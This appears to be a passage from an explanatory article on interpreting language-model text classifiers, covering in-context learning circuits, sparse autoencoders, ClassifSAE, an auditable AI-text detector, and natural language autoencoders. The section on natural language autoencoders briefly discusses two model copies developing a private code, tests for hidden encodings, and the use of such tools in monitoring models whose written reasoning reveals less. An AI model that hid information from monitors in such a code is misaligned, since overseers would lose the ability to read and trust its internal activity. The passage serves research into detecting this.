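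The idea came from multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough measure of how much each connection between tokens matters:

$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In early layers, the connections from the text to the label words were strong. In later layers, the connections from the label words to the final position dominated.

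Wang and colleagues then stopped the label words from attending to earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the output considerably, but doing it in the last five layers or to random other words had little effect. They also measured how well attention to the label words in later layers predicted which label the model chose. The area under the curve was about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

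Finally, they replaced the examples with the stored hidden states of their label words and formatting, such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J gave the same label as with the full examples 89 percent of the time. When they stored random words from the examples instead of the label words, agreement was 49 percent, or 71 percent for the best of 20 random selections. The label words therefore held much of the information GPT-J used from the examples. But these models were not good classifiers, and with one example per label, GPT2-XL scored only 61 percent on SST-2, where guessing gives 50.

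*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) tested Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and revised the first step. The best representation of an example's text appears on the token just before the label, often a colon, and the label word then copies it. Neutral punctuation again stores information about the text. The copying was almost the same when the label was wrong. Disabling the proposed steps severely damaged performance, although the study also found other routes to an answer.

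The most detailed account comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, who studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the labels from the examples. They made two kinds of change:

1. They exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt. The effect on the answer passed through the *values* at the label tokens, which are what attention copies.
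2. They replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class. The effect passed through the *keys* at the label tokens, which determine how much attention each token receives.

Each label token therefore works like an entry in a lookup table. The key holds the class of the example's sentence, and the value holds its label. Later heads compare the new sentence's class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer, so the entry's effect came from the sentence's class, not its wording.

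In Qwen3-4B, the lookup is spread across about ninety heads that read the entries. The twenty that Gao and Gao tested together accounted for about 60 percent of the effect of changing the examples' classes. The lookup works poorly until labels repeat. With one example per class, the model wrote the correct label only about 20 percent of the time, because it often wrote neither label. That rose to between 60 and 80 percent with two examples per class and to 96 percent with six.

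Real labels like "positive" have meanings of their own, which can influence the model alongside the examples in the prompt. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running the same prompts with meaningful labels and with those labels swapped. The examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 to the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities, and the words' meanings contributed 2.2 to 2.7. An explanation that mentions only the examples would therefore leave out almost half of what favoured the correct label.

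### From words to a label

The best-supported step in classifying "The film is not bad" is that the model uses a sentiment direction, since changing this direction altered the labels that models gave to real reviews. The claim that models store sentiment on punctuation has similar support, but mainly from one small model. The effect of labelled examples on the answer is even clearer, at least for choices between two labels in models of three to four billion parameters. Researchers have seen "bad" lose or reverse its negative score when it is negated, but they have not identified the calculation that causes this.

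Researchers have only partly explained the final step, in which the model turns stored sentiment into a written label. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads that completed the template sentences. Patching everything these heads received at the adjective and verb flipped 97 percent of the answers, while patching only the sentiment direction flipped 58 percent. The heads must also have used information that this direction doesn't capture, even though each sentence had only two opinion words, which always agreed.

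All these experiments used decoder models. Tigges and colleagues compare the commas in their experiments to the marker token in BERT-style classifiers, but encoders like BERT have that token from the start, so they may rely less on punctuation to store sentiment.

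## Finding a classifier's features with sparse autoencoders, and putting hidden states into words

A researcher who looks only for a sentiment direction may miss other properties that a classifier relies on, such as the name of a news agency. Sparse autoencoders search hidden states for many directions at once, without a predefined list of concepts, and people then work out what each direction represents. Natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, turn a hidden state directly into a written description.

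### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single number inside the network. Many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it hard to tell how a classifier works by looking at its neurons, as people could if each one stood for a single property of a text, such as praise for the acting.

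The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network that has to represent more properties than it has neurons gives each property its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers but represents three properties of a film review:

| Property | Direction |
|---|---|
| Praise for the acting | (1, 0) |
| Criticism of the plot | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Mention of a sequel | (−0.5, −0.87) |

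The first number rises with praise for the acting and falls with criticism of the plot or a mention of a sequel. The number is ambiguous on its own, although each feature direction has one clear meaning.

Cammarata disputes this explanation in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable. With better tools, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. The estimate is preliminary, and it depends on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weaker responses one includes. If it holds up, researchers may be able to explain a classifier through its own neurons, without training a second network to untangle them.

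### How a sparse autoencoder separates the properties

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ usually sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and a feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. Training minimises

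$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises activations, so that only a few features are active at a time. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

Suppose the encoder and decoder in the example both use the three directions in the table, with no biases. A review that only praises the acting has the hidden state (1, 0). The encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5 and sets the negative values to zero, so only the acting feature fires. A review that also criticises the plot has the hidden state (0.5, 0.87). The encoder then outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right two features fire, but at half strength. If all three properties are present, their directions cancel out and nothing fires. The method therefore depends on few of the overlapping properties being present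 at once.

The autoencoder's loss contains nothing about labels or meanings, so someone has to study the texts on which a feature fires and name it. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, the classifier doesn't compute its label from these features, so a feature can accurately describe part of the hidden state without affecting the label.

### ClassifSAE

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted sparse autoencoders to look for features that affect the label. Their method, ClassifSAE, learns only from texts in the classification task and needs about 10,000 to 100,000 of them. It uses one hidden state per text, taken from the token just before the label in a decoder, or from the marker token in an encoder like BERT.

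A linear classifier trains alongside the autoencoder to predict the language model's own label, even when that label is wrong, from a small group of the features. This pushes the features that matter for the task into that group, while the other features help rebuild the rest of the hidden state. The explanation uses only the features in that group.

Le Bail and colleagues also limited how often a feature may fire, because some features had fired on a large share of the texts and had risen and fallen together. They set the limit at 10 percent. In a batch of 500 texts, training leaves each feature's 50 strongest activations alone and penalises all the others:

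$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin I_j} |z_{ij}|$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on text $i$, and $I_j$ is the set of 50 texts that activate it most.

The total loss gives label prediction a weight of 1, and the reconstruction error and rate penalty weights of 0.01 each. The terms are on different scales, but this weighting could still encourage features that detect little besides the label, as the correction step may have done in CB-LLM. Some features do look more specific than the labels. In a GPT-J model fine-tuned on AG News, one covered technology companies and another covered cybersecurity and spam.

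### Measuring whether the features matter and make sense

*Recovery accuracy* is the share of texts that keep their label when the rebuilt hidden state replaces the original one. A high value means the features retain the information that the later layers use to assign the label.

To measure a feature's causal effect, Le Bail and colleagues set its activation to zero in the rebuilt state and check whether the label changes. The average effect depends on which texts they count. If a feature fires on 50 of 1,000 texts and removing it flips 20 labels, it changes the label on 2 percent of all texts but on 40 percent of the texts where it fired. They compare methods by the second figure because the first makes any rare feature look unimportant.

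For readability, they use a separate sentence-embedding model, like the one that scored concepts for CB-LLM. A feature's coherence is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the $N$ texts that activate it:

$$\text{coherence}(j) = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i < i'} \cos\bigl(e(s_i),\, e(s_{i'})\bigr)$$

where $e(s_i)$ is the embedding of text $s_i$. Many features have tiny activations that are probably noise, so a clustering step first separates the texts that clearly activate the feature from the rest.

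The tests covered seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and four datasets: AG News, IMDb, offensive tweets, and tweets with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. Each method extracted 20 features. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits hidden states into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP learns directions from which the classifier's predictions can be recovered, and HI-Concept adds a training term that rewards directions whose removal changes the output. The table averages the results over all models and datasets. Coherence is measured in standard deviations, and a score of 0 means that texts sharing a feature are no more alike than any two texts in the dataset.

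| Method | Labels kept after rebuilding | Labels flipped by removing an active feature | Coherence | Texts on which a feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

HI-Concept's features have the largest effect on the label, and ClassifSAE's are the most coherent. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods trade causal effect against readability. Part of this trade-off seems unavoidable. A feature that means "this review is negative" fires on half the reviews, and removing it may well flip the label, but it explains almost nothing. A feature for complaints about the soundtrack is much more informative, but removing it will rarely flip a label, because most reviews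 that complain about the soundtrack also complain about something else.

For GPT-J on IMDb, HI-Concept's features were at the uninformative extreme. They fired on 74 percent of the reviews on average, and removing one flipped 59 percent of the labels where it had fired, compared with 2 percent for ClassifSAE. The order was reversed for Llama on the same reviews, with 22 percent for ClassifSAE and 0.5 percent for HI-Concept, so an average over seven models is a poor guide to any one classifier.

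The coherence measure is also much less useful for sentiment than for news topics. On IMDb, every method scored between 0.29 and 0.31 before standardisation, and ICA, whose features fire on every review, scored about 0.30. The embeddings apparently capture that all the texts are about films but hardly separate praise from complaint. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had the highest coherence for every model and task, but in their results it ranked first in 22 of the 28 combinations. Three of the six exceptions are on IMDb.

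Removing several features at once gives clearer evidence of whether they have separate roles. In Pythia 1B on AG News, the researchers removed a growing share of the features associated with one topic. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily. With the standard autoencoder, it fell less at first and matched ClassifSAE's drop only when the whole group was removed, which suggests that those features duplicated one another.

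ClassifSAE also trains quickly, because it doesn't have to run the language model again after saving the hidden states. For Llama on AG News, training took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept.

All these results come from near the top of the network, just before the last layer in decoders and just before the classification head in encoders. Little computation remains at that point, so the features explain only the last step, from hidden state to label, and not how the words produced the hidden state. When Le Bail and colleagues tried earlier layers in two of their models, fewer labels stayed the same after reconstruction.

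Le Bail and colleagues used integrated gradients to connect features back to words, with a feature's activation as the output to explain. In one example, Pythia 1B had labelled a report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball "World" instead of "Sports". Three features fired. Two were associated with sports, but the third, associated with world news, fired strongly on "(AFP) AFP", the abbreviation of a French news agency. A word-importance map might also have highlighted the abbreviation, but the feature suggests why it mattered, which is that the classifier had apparently learned to link the agency with foreign news. The researchers attribute the error to this feature because of its high activation. Removing it and checking whether the label changed to "Sports" would be a stronger test.

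### Searching for the features behind errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, an interactive tool that helps developers find which of an autoencoder's thousands of features go with a classifier's mistakes. The paper demonstrates the tool on a BERT classifier for AG News, whose hidden states each have 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which 8 fire on each token. Unlike ClassifSAE, it uses every token in the text.

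For each feature, the tool collects the texts in which at least one token activates it and counts how often the classifier gave each label to texts of each true topic. A developer can look up, for example, which features are active in science stories that the classifier labelled "Business". The tool ranks the features by the share of their texts that were mislabelled in this way. It also shows how often each feature activates, which helps the developer spot features that rank highly because of a handful of texts.

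Many of the features have an obvious subject, such as hostages, sports scores or Nintendo consoles, but their weaker activations are less clear. The texts that activated one feature most strongly were all about nuclear weapons, while those that activated it more weakly were about international conflict in general. Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to the verb "shuttled". The rankings treat strong and weak activations alike, so the texts used to calculate a feature's error rate may not match the name a person would give it.

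Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour exploring the classifier with the tool. They generally liked the rankings, but found some features impossible to interpret and others hard to reproduce with their own texts. For some texts linked to a high error rate, they thought the classifier's choice looked reasonable and wanted to read the whole article to see whether the official label was wrong. The pilot was too small to show that the tool helps people find or fix errors.

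Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A feature for company names could correlate with science stories being mislabelled as business even if the classifier ignored company names and relied on words about money in the same articles. SAEfarer is therefore useful for finding features that might cause errors, which someone can then test by removing the feature or editing the text.

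### A detector of AI-written text with readable features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, went further and built a new classifier out of the features. Schools and publishers use such detectors to accuse people of passing off AI-written text as their own, and the accused need reasons that they can contest. The procedure is as follows:

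1. Fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to tell human from AI-written text.
2. Train sparse autoencoders on its hidden states at four layers, starting from autoencoders that other researchers had already made for the ordinary model.
3. Have a Gemini model write a short description of each feature from texts on which it fires to different degrees.
4. Test the description by asking Gemini to predict from it how strongly the feature fires on 50 other texts. Discard the feature if the rank correlation with the true activations is below 0.7.
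5. Record each remaining feature's highest activation in a text, and train a linear classifier on these values.

The label is then a weighted sum of features with descriptions, as in a concept bottleneck, except that the concepts came from the hidden states and weren't named in advance. Dugan and colleagues also built versions from the ordinary Gemma model, without the fine-tuning in the first step. The table gives F1 scores on new texts from the training sources and on two collections from other sources, COLING and RAID.

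| Detector | Training sources | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma, autoencoders adapted to the task's texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

A detector built on the features of fine-tuned Gemma scores fairly close to the original detector, and it also fails on the COLING test set. But similar scores don't prove that the two flag the same texts. The features therefore explain exactly the last step of the new detector's decisions, and they explain the original's decisions only by analogy.

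The study's best evidence comes from a test of its feature descriptions. Dugan and colleagues gave a language model the description of one feature and asked it to rewrite a text to remove only that property. If the description is accurate, the detector's logit should change by about as much as the feature had contributed. For the readable version of the fine-tuned detector, the rank correlation between the logit change and the feature's contribution was 0.80 on academic peer reviews and 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts. The rewriting model was given the same description a person would read, so this tests whether the description is a reliable guide to the classifier. Other features also changed, but by less than half as much on average.

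On peer reviews, every detector the researchers trained was almost perfect, and the features show why. One feature fired on double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. "I" at the start of a sentence was among the strongest signs of a human author. A detector that relies on bold headings could mislabel a student's neatly formatted essay as AI-written. People can now see when a detector relies on such a feature and remove it, although Dugan and colleagues point out that a consistent formatting habit may be legitimate evidence of AI authorship.

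The descriptions tend to be too broad. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the test texts never contain "Tom" without "Hello" before it, a description that mentions only "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the features examined fired exactly where their descriptions implied, and the rest fired in only some of those places.

### When simple baselines do as well

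Earlier, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers work better with autoencoder features than with the hidden states those features come from. They reasoned that if autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, classifiers built on those concepts should be more accurate, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included judging whether a headline came from a front page and whether a tweet was happy.

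For each task, the researchers trained one set of probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, choosing the features whose activations differed most between the two classes. They trained another set, including logistic regression and small neural networks, directly on the model's hidden states. They then selected the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might after trying them all. Adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average result on new data. It also didn't help when there were few examples or one class was rare. In separate comparisons, plain logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probes when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

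A readable feature can mislead. In a task that involved spotting the phrase "living room", one feature was almost perfect on English text, with an area under the curve of 0.99. On French translations this fell to 0.64, because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The natural name for the feature, "mentions of living rooms", was wrong, but this only became clear when it was tested on a new kind of text.

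The study also examined the kind of discovery SAEfarer is meant to support. A feature that fires on full stops was good at separating ChatGPT's writing from human writing, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with one. Another feature led the researchers to notice wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voting together disagreed with 25 percent of its labels. But plain logistic regression on the hidden states pointed to the same problems, firing most strongly on punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset and flagging many of the same mislabelled sentences in CoLA.

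This result undermines the case for using autoencoder features to make a classifier more accurate or robust. It also weakens claims that a discovery required an autoencoder if nobody tried a simple probe first. The same doubt applies to Dugan's high scores on unfamiliar text. Dugan and colleagues compared their classifier with a fine-tuned model and other detectors, so the gain could come from using ordinary Gemma's hidden states rather than from the autoencoder. The right baseline would be logistic regression on those same hidden states. Dugan and colleagues regard readability, not accuracy, as the main benefit of such classifiers.

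The critique mostly doesn't apply to ClassifSAE's main purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues trained new probes to predict human labels, whereas ClassifSAE tries to explain labels an existing classifier has already given, and tests its features by removing them. A logistic regression probe might predict those labels just as well, but it gives only one direction per label, which can't separate technology companies from cybersecurity. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that breaking a decision into several independent features may be an advantage, and say their study isn't a wholesale critique of autoencoders.

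### Turning a hidden state into sentences

Autoencoder features still need names, and a short name may describe a feature poorly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with text. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state.

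If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it gets a higher reward for a description that leads to a more accurate reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

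$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked the finished descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

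### Evidence, and false statements

Editing these descriptions provides the most direct evidence that they reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse instead, and rebuilt a hidden state from both the original and the edited description. They added the difference between the two to the model's real hidden state. This had the intended effect about half the time, and the new line typically ended in "mouse" or "house".

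In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number and told that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the same procedure made odd numbers much more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit contained no word that the model could repeat in its answer.

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme of a text were more often correct than names, quotations and other details. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often correct than those that appeared once. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements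 were false. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false statements.

Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model is doing with it. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it might infer something that the hidden state doesn't contain, such as a plausible reason for a negative label, and this would look exactly like a correct reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern themselves. A sparse autoencoder's simple encoder leaves less room for this kind of error.

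The method also takes a lot of compute. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing the hidden state just before a label is practical, but describing every token of a 400-token review would require generating about 200,000 tokens.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable parts, and now favours safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to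 be the main safeguard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey argues partly that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps, so their written reasoning reveals less. This also applies to prompted classifiers. But the update is about monitoring powerful general-purpose models, and a classifier with a few labels poses a narrower problem. A developer who suspects that news agency names affect the topic label needs to find and test one feature, which doesn't require a complete account of the network.

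### Tests on classification

ClassifSAE and the AI-text detector have both been tested causally on real classification tasks. The evidence for natural language autoencoders is much weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked training with five evaluations, and on the one called "Classification", the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent. These evaluations check whether the descriptions contain information that the hidden state should hold. They don't show that the information determined a label, and the researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably score highly too. The editing experiments do test causation, but they involved a rhyme and a choice of number.

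A description could rebuild 80 percent of the variance in a review's hidden state and still lose the part that decides between "positive" and "negative", because the sentiment direction accounts for a small part of that state. Recovery accuracy, the measure used for ClassifSAE, would reveal this loss. Researchers could rebuild the hidden state just before the label from its description and count how many reviews keep their label. They could then change "finds the plot dull" to "finds the plot gripping" in the description, rebuild the state again, and see whether the label flips.
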